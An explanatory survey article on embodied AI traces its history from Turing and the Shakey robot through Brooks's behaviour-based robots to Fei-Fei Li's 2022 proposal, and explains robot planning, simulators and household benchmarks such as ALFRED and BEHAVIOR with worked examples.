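# Embodied AI, from Fei-Fei Li's proposal to language models that plan for robots

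## What embodied AI is and how a robot turns a goal into movement

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a body, either a physical robot or a simulated one in a virtual room. A chatbot, which takes in text and produces text, has no body in this sense. A household robot sees a kitchen through its cameras and changes something there with its arm, so the next camera image depends on what the arm did. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) centres its definition on this interaction. An embodied agent acts on its environment and learns from the reaction, whereas a language model learns mostly from a fixed set of text. The paper applies the term broadly, even to a telecommunications router that adapts to network traffic. Shaoshan Liu and Shuang Wu, in a post for Communications of the ACM, use it only for physical things such as robots,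 which is the more common use. The subject belongs to computer vision as much as to robotics, and in 2022 the vision researcher Fei-Fei Li named it among the next great problems of her field.

### From an instruction to a movement

*Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use large pretrained models to decide what to do, gives the example of the instruction "put the cup in the cabinet" when the cabinet is closed. A person would barely notice that the task has parts, but for a robot it involves quite different kinds of problems, and engineers have usually written separate software for each.

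Perception comes first. From camera images and the readings of its own joints, the robot has to establish where the cup is, where the cabinet is and whether the door is shut. Its view is always partial, since a camera cannot see through a door and the arm may hide the cup. So the robot needs an estimate that it carries forward from one moment to the next. In the formal theory this estimate is a belief: a probability for every possible state of the world, given everything the robot has observed and done so far. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, the belief *b* changes by this rule:

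b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, with T as the chance that the action turns state *s* into state *s′*. Z then weights each predicted state by how well it fits the sensor readings. Suppose the robot's belief that the door is shut is 0.5, and it looks again without touching anything. Its detector reports "shut" for 90 per cent of shut doors and 20 per cent of open ones. A report of "shut" raises the belief to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Real scenes have too many possible states to compute such sums exactly, so most robots keep a cruder record, such as a map or a list of objects and their relations.

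In task planning, a component called the planner selects the steps and their order. Classical planners work from a list of available actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it can start) and effects (what it changes). Placing the cup in the cabinet requires an open door, so the planner adds a step to open it. The order matters too, because a one-armed robot that picks up the cup first has no free hand to open the door.

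Motion planning then finds a collision-free path for the arm, first to the door handle and later from the table to the shelf. A step can make sense in the plan and still have no such path, for instance if the door is half open and leaves no room for the hand. The planner then has to change the plan so that the robot opens the door wider. Methods that check the plan and the arm's path against each other are called task and motion planning.

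Control is the lowest layer. A controller is fast software that turns a target position or speed into motor commands and corrects for disturbances. While the robot holds the cup in the air, the controller must keep the grip firm enough not to drop it and gentle enough not to break it.

Engineers usually give a robot skills, which are reusable behaviours that last many time steps, such as opening a drawer or picking up a cup, so that it doesn't have to plan each small arm movement from scratch. Hu and colleagues use a standard formal definition in which a skill has three parts: the conditions under which it may start, a policy, and a condition that ends it. A policy is a rule, now usually a trained network, that maps what the robot observes to its next movement. The planner picks a skill, and the skill's policy drives the arm until the skill succeeds or fails, something unexpected happens,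 or a time limit runs out. The planner then picks again.

In a closed loop, the result of each action can change the next one. If the cup slips out of the gripper halfway to the cabinet, a closed-loop robot detects the slip and goes back for the cup. Without the loop, the arm would continue to the shelf and open an empty gripper. Loops can run at several levels at once, with the controller adjusting the grip many times a second and the planner revising the order of steps every few seconds or minutes. The division into layers also varies by design. Some learned policies are end-to-end, meaning that a single network takes in the instruction and outputs motor commands.

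### What language and multimodal models take in and put out

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on text to predict what comes next and can also follow instructions. In a robot, it takes an instruction, some context and a description of the available skills, and produces a list of steps or a program that calls those skills. Other software has to check that output against the actual scene.

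A multimodal model takes in images or other inputs as well as text, and one that combines images with text is often called a vision-language model (VLM). A VLM can output a description of the scene, a plan, or a location in the image, such as the position of a cup's handle. The arm can use that location only after it is converted from image coordinates into the robot's own, and only if the cup has not moved since the camera took the picture.

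A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints, and outputs robot actions. These may be either discrete codes that stand for movements or short runs of continuous movement. The output has to suit the robot's body and the rate at which its controller takes commands.

Models of all these kinds learn general knowledge about objects, what people use them for and where they keep them. An LLM can learn from its training that cups belong in kitchen cabinets and that a cabinet door must be open before a cup goes in, but its training contains nothing about whether this cabinet is shut today or whether this robot's arm reaches the upper shelf. Grounding, the problem of connecting words and plans to what is in the scene and what the robot can do, is much older than language models.

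### From Turing to Shakey

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) ended his paper on whether machines can think by asking where work on such machines should begin. He wrote that many people thought a very abstract activity, such as chess, would be best. Another option was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

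Turing also favored teaching a machine because programming it directly would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. A program that imitated a child's mind might be much shorter, and education could supply the rest. Turing did not think the machine needed a body to learn. He pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as evidence that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

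Chess got most of the early attention, partly because it was feasible. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) discusses an essay Turing wrote around 1948. Turing argued that learning a language would probably require a machine with a body, but that it depended too heavily on sense organs and movement to be practical. He settled on games and codebreaking because they needed little contact with the outside world.

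Shakey was the first serious attempt to give a moving machine this kind of abstract planning. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on it from 1966 to 1972, and the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page lists it as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors and a radio link to a large computer. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them.

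*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which reprints the project's technical reports, describes the system as five levels. The bottom level was the vehicle with its radio link. The second level consisted of low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of intermediate actions such as PUSH and GO TO, which correspond roughly to what roboticists now call skills. The fourth level was a planner, STRIPS, and the fifth was an executive program, PLANEX, which started each action in a plan and monitored the result. All of them used a model of the world made up of logical statements about things such as which room a box was in and which doors were open.

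Each action in STRIPS had a list of preconditions, a list of statements to delete from the model and a list of statements to add. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective that two of the robot's builders helped to write, gives the example of moving block A from block C to block B. The move requires that A is on C and that nothing is on top of A or B. Afterwards the program deletes "A is on C" and "B is clear" and adds "A is on B" and "C is clear". In the same notation, placing the cup would require "the hand holds the cup" and "the cabinet is open". STRIPS searched for an action whose additions included the goal, turned that action's unmet preconditions into new goals, and continued until it reached something the robot could do immediately. If the cabinet were closed, it would therefore plan to open it before placing the cup.

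Nilsson reprints the plan for an experiment, with its expected results, that shows how the parts would work together. A person types an English instruction to block a certain door with box 2. A language program converts it into a logical formula, and STRIPS produces five actions: go to a door, pass through it, go to the next door, pass through that, and push the box into place. While Shakey is on its way, the experimenters put a box that is missing from its model in front of the second door. A vision routine measures the box, names it BOX3 and records that it blocks the door. Because STRIPS stored its plans with variables in place of particular rooms and doors, PLANEX can look for another version of the same plan, and it finds a route through a neighbouring room. STRIPS would have to plan again only if no version fitted. Peter Hart, one of the builders, writes in the retrospective that a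 chasm separates planning for a physical robot from planning that only prints out its answer, and he counts this ability to recover among the critical parts of the software.

Shakey did all this in surroundings that its makers had simplified. They built the blocks and wedges specially, painted them plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and arranged the lighting to remove nearly all shadows. Even so, according to Brooks, robots of this type "operated excruciatingly slowly" and spent much of their computing time on perception and the world model. The surroundings changed only when a person secretly moved a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, another contributor to the retrospective, doubts that Shakey covered a kilometre in total. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), who wrote the planning software, remarked that such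 chores seem to need little intelligence yet raise hard conceptual problems. The project ended in 1972, when its funders turned to other subjects, but most modern planners use Shakey's action rules or something derived from them.

### Robots without a central planner

Brooks thought the trouble lay in the design itself, which he called sense-model-plan-act. The robot looked at the world, built a model of it, and then planned inside the model while ignoring the world. He argued that a complete model of one's surroundings is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. In his view, most of what people do in a day is routine activity in friendly but always changing surroundings, and very little is problem-solving. He also appealed to evolution, since human reasoning arrived late, on top of abilities that other animals already had. He expected that studying those abilities would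 show how reasoning could be organised.

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) presents his alternative, along with a series of mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Shakey's layers passed a goal down from the planner to the motors, whereas each layer in Brooks's robots connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour by itself. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Engineers could add a layer without rebuilding those beneath it, and no part of the machine held an overall plan. Brooks called robots situated if they deal with the here and now instead of an abstract description, and embodied if they experience the world directly through a body. Lungarella and Gomez trace the embodied AI movement to this work, which began in the 1980s.

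The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. A program that works inside an operating system or a database also faces a real environment, and experiments on it cost much less. That is a good objection to the claim that all AI must start from robots, but it doesn't help much if the goal is to build a robot. Other researchers proposed a compromise, with a symbolic planner on top of quick reactive behaviours. Brooks dismissed it because he thought the reactive part improved performance only a little and postponed the point at which the reasoning part would fail. He was judging the symbolic planners of 1990, but most robots that take their steps from a language model today are still built along similar lines.

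Developmental psychology also supported the embodied view. In 2005, the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser set out the embodiment hypothesis, that intelligence emerges as an agent interacts with its environment through sensing and moving. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, they draw six lessons from babies for building intelligent machines. They recommend several senses at once, gradual development, use of the physical world, exploration, a social setting and a language.

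Nine-month-old infants who want a toy under a transparent box tend to reach straight at it and hit the wall, although they can find the opening in an opaque box. Infants who had transparent buckets among their toys for the previous month found the opening quickly. In another test, an experimenter hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, in a second. Infants of eight to ten months still reach for the first place, and they stop making this error at about the time they begin to move around by themselves. Infants whom researchers put in wheeled walkers months before they could crawl got past the error earlier. Three-month-olds with an ankle tied by ribbon to a hanging mobile discover within minutes that kicking moves it, though nobody has set them the task.

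These results are strong evidence that acting in the world changes what an infant learns. None of them involves a machine, so the advice to engineers rests on analogy. A body could also be a good route to intelligence without being the only one. The sixth lesson differs a little from the other five. Smith and Gasser hold that language "changes everything" because words give a child access to what other people know, including things the child has never experienced directly. They add that such knowledge may lack the richness of experience but can supplement it.

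Much of the research that followed took place in simulators, where a virtual robot could practise without breaking anything, but the older difficulty remained. In the cup example, a planner like Shakey's would open the cabinet first if someone had already written down that cabinets have doors, that doors block hands and that cups can go on shelves. A real kitchen holds hundreds of kinds of objects, each with its own facts to write down, and a request such as "tidy up after breakfast" is not a logical formula that a planner can use as its goal. Brooks's robots needed no list of facts and could find their way through a busy office, but they had no component that could accept the request.

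## Fei-Fei Li's proposal of 2022

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made her proposal in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022), an essay with Ranjay Krishna of the University of Washington. It appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Most of the essay covers the history of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Li's team built to teach computers to recognise objects. Embodied AI gets one paragraph near the end, so the case for it rests largely on the ImageNet example.

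Li and Krishna use "north star" to mean a fundamental problem that can draw a whole discipline into working on it. Turing set one for AI when he asked how to tell whether a computer deserves to be called intelligent. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, the 1950s meeting that started the field, set another when they proposed machines that use language and form concepts. Problems this general are hard to work on directly, so Li's team had to turn the aim of recognising objects into something other researchers could train their programs on and compete at.

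### ImageNet as the precedent

Li chose object recognition for two reasons. People were storing more and more digital photographs and needed a way to search them. Humans are also very good at recognizing objects, and can tell a tiger from a lamb within about 300 milliseconds. Neuroscientists had found brain regions that respond to particular objects, which Li and Krishna take as a sign that the ability matters for survival.

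To a computer, a photograph is only an array of numbers. Through the 1990s researchers designed templates by hand to capture the essential features of each kind of object. The templates failed because photographs of the same kind of object vary so much. Dogs, for example, differ in breed, pose and background. Most of the field was trying to improve its algorithms, but Li's team thought that even the best algorithm would fail on real photographs if it had learned from a narrow set of examples. The most popular data set then covered only twenty kinds of object.

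The team collected 15 million images from the internet and sorted them into 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The categories included more than 800 kinds of bird. A search for "German shepherd" returned mostly centred portraits, so the team also searched for phrases such as "German shepherd in the kitchen" and translated its queries into other languages. Princeton undergraduates began the labelling but were too slow, so between 2007 and 2009 the team hired about 50,000 people in 167 countries to label and check the pictures through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

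From 2010 to 2017 the team also ran a yearly contest. Entrants trained their programs on the same part of ImageNet, then ran them on images not used in training. In 2012 a neural network later known as AlexNet beat the runner-up by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. The contest ended after the best entries reached 97.3 per cent accuracy, compared with about 95 per cent for people. By then researchers were also using networks trained on ImageNet as a starting point for other vision tasks, such as locating objects in a picture.

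Li and Krishna acknowledge that a network can learn to label snow as "wolf" because photos of wolves often show snow, and that some labels for people carried stereotypes the team had not thought about. They also report a worry that shared benchmarks encourage researchers to build models that score well on a flawed measure without being better. A benchmark for robots would have the same weakness.

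### One paragraph on robots

Li and Krishna call embodied AI one of the biggest north stars for future research and describe it as robotics for tasks such as navigation, manipulation (handling objects) and instruction following. They include "any tangible and intelligent machine that moves through space", such as self-driving cars, robot vacuums and factory arms, not only humanoid robots. Research on embodied AI would have to deal with the variety of human tasks, "from folding laundry to exploring a new city", just as ImageNet had tried to capture the variety of real photographs.

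Li and Krishna name a benchmark only in the paragraph's endnote, where they cite BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities that Li's group had presented in November 2021, and two older simulated environments, AI2-THOR from 2017 and VirtualHome from 2018. These examples don't quite fit their definition, because a program that acts in a virtual kitchen is not a tangible machine.

The 2022 proposal pairs embodied AI with two related problems, visual reasoning and understanding people. Visual reasoning includes working out three-dimensional relations from a flat image, as a robot must do if someone asks it to fetch the metal mug that is to the left of the cereal bowl. Understanding people includes guessing why they act as they do. A five-year-old who sees a man open a refrigerator can guess that he is probably hungry, but computers in 2022 could not reliably make such guesses. A useful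 household robot would need all three abilities to find the right mug, carry it without spilling, and notice whether the man wants it now.

ImageNet is only a partial precedent for robotics. Its photographs already existed on the web, and a worker could check a label just by looking at the picture. The web had no comparable supply of records of robots folding laundry. Each action a robot takes also changes the scene it faces next, unlike a program's answer about a test photograph, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Li later acknowledged the data problem in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with the foundation that supports some of her work, where she said that bringing data into robot training is much harder than collecting pictures. Her group hopes to train mostly on simulated data and to close the gap to the real world with a much smaller amount of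 real data. The goal given in the interview is robot prototypes that can perform 1,000 everyday household tasks, a number that does not appear in the essay.

### Who proposed embodied AI

Embodied AI is older than Li and Krishna's 2022 essay. Popular accounts sometimes credit Li with proposing it, but she and Krishna do not claim this. Brooks described his robots as embodied in 1991, Smith and Gasser published their embodiment hypothesis in 2005, and the simulators in the essay's endnote are several years older than the essay.

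The credit probably comes from Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways*, which appeared in June 2022, soon after the essay. It opens with Li's invention of ImageNet and then turns to what she looked for next, which puts her at the start of the story. The education writer Stephen Downes simplified the story further in a summary of the article, describing the field as "based on the work of Princeton scientist Fei-Fei Li", although Li had left Princeton for Stanford years before.

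The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) instead traces the concept to Turing's 1950 paper. Turing raised the idea there, but only as one of two options.

Li brought the problem into computer vision and proposed a method for working on it. Brooks had argued about what kind of machine could be intelligent at all, while Li and Krishna took for granted that robots were worth building. They asked their colleagues to do for household tasks what ImageNet had done for photographs, by creating a large and varied set of problems that every group could attempt. Because Li had led ImageNet, the request carried more weight with vision researchers than it would have coming from a roboticist.

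### Bodies that learn faster

Li's group had also published a study closer to the older tradition. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese, Li and colleagues (2021) asked how a body's shape affects what it can learn. They used a physics simulator to study creatures with a spherical head and cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. Even with fewer than ten limbs, about 10¹⁸ different bodies are possible.

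Each run began with 576 unique creatures. Every creature learned to move by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, over five million interactions with its surroundings. Its average reward at the end of training was its fitness. The program then repeatedly drew four creatures at random, picked the fittest and made a copy with a small change, such as an extra pair of limbs or a longer leg. The copy inherited its parent's body but not what the parent had learned. Each new creature replaced the oldest one. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over some ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

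The creatures evolved in three environments: flat ground, rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and rough ground where they also had to push a box to a target. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or controlling a ball. Every creature started with an untrained controller, so any difference in performance had to come from its body. The bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough ground did better than the flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight tasks. When the researchers cut the training to a fifth, the advantage grew.

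Later generations also learned faster, although selection depended only on final performance. In a February 2021 preprint, Gupta and colleagues report that the best creatures' average time to reach a fixed standard halved within ten generations. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, a conjecture more than a century old that descendants can acquire early in life behaviour that their ancestors learned late, without directly inheriting the learning. The later bodies were also more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control, though the evidence for that explanation is correlational.

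Li has also received some undeserved credit for this study. The review *Exploring Embodied Intelligence in Soft Robotics* credits her team with an "embodied intelligence computing framework", which is a fair description of the software. It also wrongly credits them with the first demonstration of the Baldwin effect. The journal version of the study cites earlier simulations of the effect, including one with soft robots. Stanford University's plain-language account, *How Bodies Get Smarts*, presents the findings as a sign that embodiment is key to the evolution of intelligence. That goes too far, because every creature in the experiment had a body. The study compared bodies that made learning to move easier or harder, and it defined an intelligent body as one that helps learning. The results are good evidence that the choice of body matters to a robot's training, but they have little bearing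 on whether a mind needs a body.

### Does a web-trained model in a robot count?

People disagree about what makes an AI "embodied". In the broad sense, any AI that controls a body qualifies. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as AI integrated with physical systems such as robots, drones and vehicles. Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses the term broadly. In the Associated Press article *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), he calls physical and embodied AI "kind of the evolution of what we used to call robotics".

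In the strong sense of the term, intelligence has to grow out of a body's own interaction with its surroundings. Hao, Tang and Zheng of Tianjin University adopt a definition of this kind in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a Chinese survey of the field's main challenges and techniques. They define embodied intelligence as a mode in which an agent interacts through its own physical body, learns as it perceives and acts, and forms its abilities to think and carry out tasks in that way. The roboticist Ricardo Tellez (2026) is stricter. In *Embodied AI*, he objects that people now apply the term to anything with an algorithm on a robot, even a camera program that detects a person. Used this way, he considers it a marketing term for ordinary AI.

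A language model that learned from web text and now controls a robot qualifies under one sense but not the other. Tellez says that it doesn't qualify, and the best argument for his view is that the model has never had to connect its own movements with their results. A web page about cups records what someone else saw or did, not what happened when this robot reached for a cup, missed, and saw it roll away. Tellez holds that understanding can only come from acting and seeing the results. Putting the model in a robot gives it something to control but doesn't change how it learned what it already knows. Smith and Gasser's examples of infants who moved around early give this view some support.

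Tellez also argues that animals are the only proven example of intelligence and that all of them learn through such a loop. This argument is weaker, because a trait that all animals share, such as eating, is not necessarily required for intelligence.

The best case for including the robot is that it now sees the cup, moves, sees what happened and chooses its next step accordingly. Its knowledge came from elsewhere, but so does much of a person's. Smith and Gasser themselves held that language gives children access to things they have never experienced. Even the creatures in the evolution study began life with an advantage that did not come from their own interaction, because selection among their ancestors had shaped their bodies. Li's view also supports this case. In a remark that Downes quotes from the Quanta article, she says that the meaning of embodiment is "not the body itself" but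 the need and ability to interact. Tellez also concedes that nobody knows how to build something like a language model from a physical robot's own experience, so his definition would exclude nearly everything that researchers now call embodied AI.

In the Science and Technology Daily article, Li Bohan, a researcher at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, suggests a more useful criterion for embodied AI, which is whether the machine perceives and interacts in real time and on its own. He excludes robots that only carry out preset instructions or hold a conversation through an AI interface. A robot that uses a language model only to answer visitors' questions would therefore not qualify, but it would if the model chose the robot's steps and revised them as the scene changed.

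The strong sense is still useful as a hypothesis about where competence comes from, and robots trained on web data can help test it. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if they learn to handle unfamiliar objects with little experience of their own, and somewhat more plausible if they keep failing at contact, force and balance, which text barely records.

### Spatial intelligence

Since 2024 Li has worked mainly on what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to see, understand and reason about the three-dimensional world. She co-founded the company World Labs to work on it and explained her reasons in a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*. The essay describes language models as "wordsmiths in the dark", which have learned a great deal without experience of the things they describe. People use spatial intelligence when they park a car, catch a set of keys or pour coffee without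 looking. Li thinks that spatial intelligence supports even abstract reasoning, and that words alone cannot supply it.

As evidence, Li writes that leading multimodal models rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics. She adds that AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds. She was describing models of late 2025, and several of these claims could soon be out of date. The multimodal models had trained on images as well as text, so a lack of images can't explain all their failures. Li partly blames the usual practice of breaking images and video into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a short video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago.

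Her alternative is the world model, which represents an environment and how it changes. Li says it should generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, from text and video to gestures, and predict the state that follows a given action. In the cup example, it would predict where the cup goes when a hand nudges it. Nobody has yet found a training task for world models as simple as predicting the next word, which Li considers one of the main open problems.

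Li discusses robots mainly as learners. Training data for them is scarce, and she expects world models to supply simulated places where they can practise. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she and her team separate renderers, which produce images for people to view, from simulators, which produce geometry and physics that a program can compute with, and planners, which produce actions. (They use "planner" more broadly than is usual in robotics, to include vision-language-action models that control the arm directly.) They consider simulators the most important of the three, because a convincing video of a kitchen may have walls and objects that fall apart when a robot tries to use them. On planners, they write that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the previous two years took place in heavily constrained laboratories with few objects and short tasks,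 and that the gap to a robot that works reliably in a kitchen "remains vast".

World Labs has since moved closer to robotics. In July 2026 it took over the robotics company SceniX, and *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) calls advancing robotics the company's "north star goal". In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Li is to become AMD's chief scientist, and that she said she founded World Labs in the belief that "language alone isn't sufficient for model development".

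Li has a commercial interest in that belief, but its narrow version is hard to dispute. A text description of a kitchen doesn't specify the exact position of a handle or how hard to grip it. But text does supply many of the everyday facts that people had to write down for a planner like Shakey's. Li's criticism therefore applies most to a language model that has to run the whole robot, and much less to one that chooses the steps while other software handles the geometry.

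## Simulated homes and the BEHAVIOR benchmark

When Li and Krishna proposed household tasks as a goal for computer vision, most groups working on such tasks did not use robots. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) gives the practical reasons. Researchers tested real robots in laboratories or a few prepared rooms, because taking them into many different homes was too much work. Learning methods often need thousands of attempts, more than a robot's motors can withstand, and a half-trained robot can damage the furniture or itself. *IQA* (2017), a paper on agents that explore a room to answer questions about it, adds time and reproducibility as reasons. Two groups can run the same test in the same virtual kitchen, which is nearly impossible with two real kitchens.

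Simulator designers also have to decide how much of the physical world to leave out. Early simulators left out most of what happens when a hand touches an object, which made them fast and convenient but removed the part of housework that gives real robots the most trouble.

### Virtual rooms and what agents did in them

Li co-authored *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced AI2-THOR, a simulator that then had 32 rooms. By its first full release it had 120 rooms, a mix of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms that artists had modelled from photographs. Its main novelty was objects that change state, such as a microwave that opens, a loaf that can be sliced and a tap that runs.

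The agent in AI2-THOR is an upright capsule 1.8 metres tall. It receives a camera image and picks a command such as MoveAhead, RotateRight or PickupObject. Each command has preconditions, like the actions of Shakey's planner, and works if they are met. Trying to open a microwave from across the room fails, for example. PickupObject picks up a mug in one step, so the agent never has to close fingers around it. AI2-THOR came with no fixed task. Researchers used it to train agents to find a given object, plan household steps and answer questions, and one of the navigation models worked on a real robot after some further training.

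*VirtualHome* (2018) focused on the order of steps in household activities. Its makers paid online workers to describe typical activities at home and translate the descriptions into simple programs that a character in a game engine could carry out. A program for watching television might have the character walk to the set, switch it on and sit down on the sofa. The goal was to generate such programs automatically from a written description or a video. *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the ready-made programs as a major advantage, because each is a sequence of skills, and the lack of any way to vary a scene as a drawback. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) points out that the model that wrote the program did not see from the character's viewpoint and got no feedback from its actions. If a step failed, the model could not adjust the later ones.

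Habitat, from Facebook's AI laboratory, was built for speed. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) reports rendering more than 10,000 images a second on a single graphics processor (GPU), while AI2-THOR managed about 240 actions a second with eight copies running at once. The tradeoff was that Habitat's agents could move through photorealistic buildings but could not handle anything in them.

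The standard test in Habitat was point-to-point navigation. The agent started at a random place in a building it had never entered, without a map, and had to reach a target such as "5 metres north and 10 metres east of you". The agent in *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) received a small colour or depth image (a depth image records the distance to each point) and its position and heading relative to the start, from a sensor. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the target.

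They trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 64 GPUs for 2.5 billion steps. This took less than three days and amounts to about 80 years of experience at one step a second. The better versions then reached the target in 98 to 99.9 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar buildings. Their routes were also short. The usual measure is success weighted by path length:

SPL = S · l / max(l, p)

Here S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *l* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that reaches its target in 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.8. The best agent averaged 0.948 on the test buildings without a map, even though a single wrong turn lowers the score.

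Learned navigation needed more practice to beat classical methods, which build a map and plan a route on it. An earlier study found that it did worse than them after 5 million training steps, but it did better after 75 million, and Wijmans and colleagues saw improvement continue up to about a billion. The result depends on the position sensor, however. With only a colour camera, the agent scored 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. The nearly solved version of the problem is therefore easier than the one real robots usually face indoors, where satellite positioning is seldom accurate to within 20 centimetres.

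### ALFRED's household instructions

Shridhar and colleagues used the rooms of AI2-THOR for a harder test that requires an agent to follow written instructions such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker." The seven types of task include heating, cooling, cleaning and stacking objects. A planning program with complete knowledge of each room produced 8,055 demonstrations, averaging about 50 actions each. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote more than 25,000 sets of instructions, each with an overall goal and a list of steps.

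The agent in ALFRED sees only what is in front of it. It has 13 actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects, and one for stopping. To pick up an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image, so it has to find the object as well as name it. Some mistakes are permanent, such as slicing the only apple in the kitchen when the task requires a whole one.

The first baselines were neural networks trained to imitate the demonstrations. The best one completed 4.0 per cent of tasks in rooms it had seen during training, and none completed more than 0.5 per cent in new rooms. People given the same view and commands completed 91 per cent of 100 sampled tasks in new rooms. ALFRED also gives partial credit. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the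 hot one. An agent that puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of them and scores 50 per cent. With partial credit, the best baselines scored 9.4 per cent in familiar rooms and about 7 per cent in new ones.

The agent did much better on individual steps. When the researchers moved it through the demonstration to a given step and let it take over, it heated or cooled an object successfully nearly 90 per cent of the time, because microwaves and refrigerators look much alike from kitchen to kitchen. It found the right place about 51 per cent of the time in familiar rooms and 22 per cent in new ones, and picked up the right object about 32 per cent of the time in familiar rooms and 21 per cent in new ones. The average over all kinds of step was 68 per cent in familiar rooms and 46 per cent in new ones. A task has 7.5 such steps on average. If each succeeded independently at the average rate,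 the agent would finish about 6 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms and 0.3 per cent in new ones, which is close to what happened. This rough estimate shows how a moderate failure rate at each step can make an agent fail nearly every long task.

Differences in training partly explain the gap between 99 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The navigation agent practised for billions of steps and received a small reward whenever it got closer to the target. The ALFRED baseline learned from a fixed set of demonstrations, and there is no simple measure of how close a half-finished potato dish is to completion. Researchers still use ALFRED, sometimes giving the agent extra help. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of the software built around such agents, uses seven ALFRED tasks and gives the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres as well as the image.

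### BEHAVIOR and its hundred activities

Li's group thought existing benchmarks covered only a fraction of what people do at home. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) takes its activities from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government records how people spend their days. The group chose 100 that a simulator could handle, such as cleaning a bathtub, packing a picnic, polishing silver and chopping vegetables. The activities take place in 15 virtual houses modelled on real ones, with 1,217 object models. A near-perfect performance of an activity takes between 300 and 20,000 steps, compared with fewer than 100 in ALFRED.

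The agent has either a humanoid body with two hands or the body of Fetch, a real one-armed robot on wheels. It receives the images and other signals that the robot's own sensors would supply, and it sends movement commands 30 times a second. To open a refrigerator in this mode, the agent has to move its hand to the handle and pull, rather than send a single "open" command. Volunteers and team members also did the activities in virtual reality. Their 500 successful demonstrations, about twelve and a half hours in all, serve as a standard for judging how efficiently an agent works.

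Each activity definition describes only how the activity starts and how it should end, in a logical language called BDDL with terms such as *inside*, *on top of*, *cooked* and *soaked*. Shakey's planner also had goals of this kind, but BDDL contains no actions, so the agent may reach the end state in any way the simulated physics allows. People without a background in computer science wrote the definitions by fitting together visual blocks, and a program checked that each activity was possible in at least three houses. The simulator can generate any number of starting scenes from one definition, with different objects in different places.

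### Working out a Q-score

Srivastava and colleagues' definition of packing a lunch is a good example. At the start a basket and a bottle of water are on the kitchen counter, and a hamburger and an apple are in the refrigerator. The goal has four conditions:

1. The hamburger is inside the basket.
2. The water is inside the basket.
3. The apple is inside the basket.
4. The basket is on the counter.

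The Q-score is the share of goal conditions that are true. Suppose the robot puts the water and the apple in the basket but drops the hamburger on the floor. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 hold, so Q = 3/4 = 0.75. The success rate counts only complete tasks, so this attempt counts as a failure.

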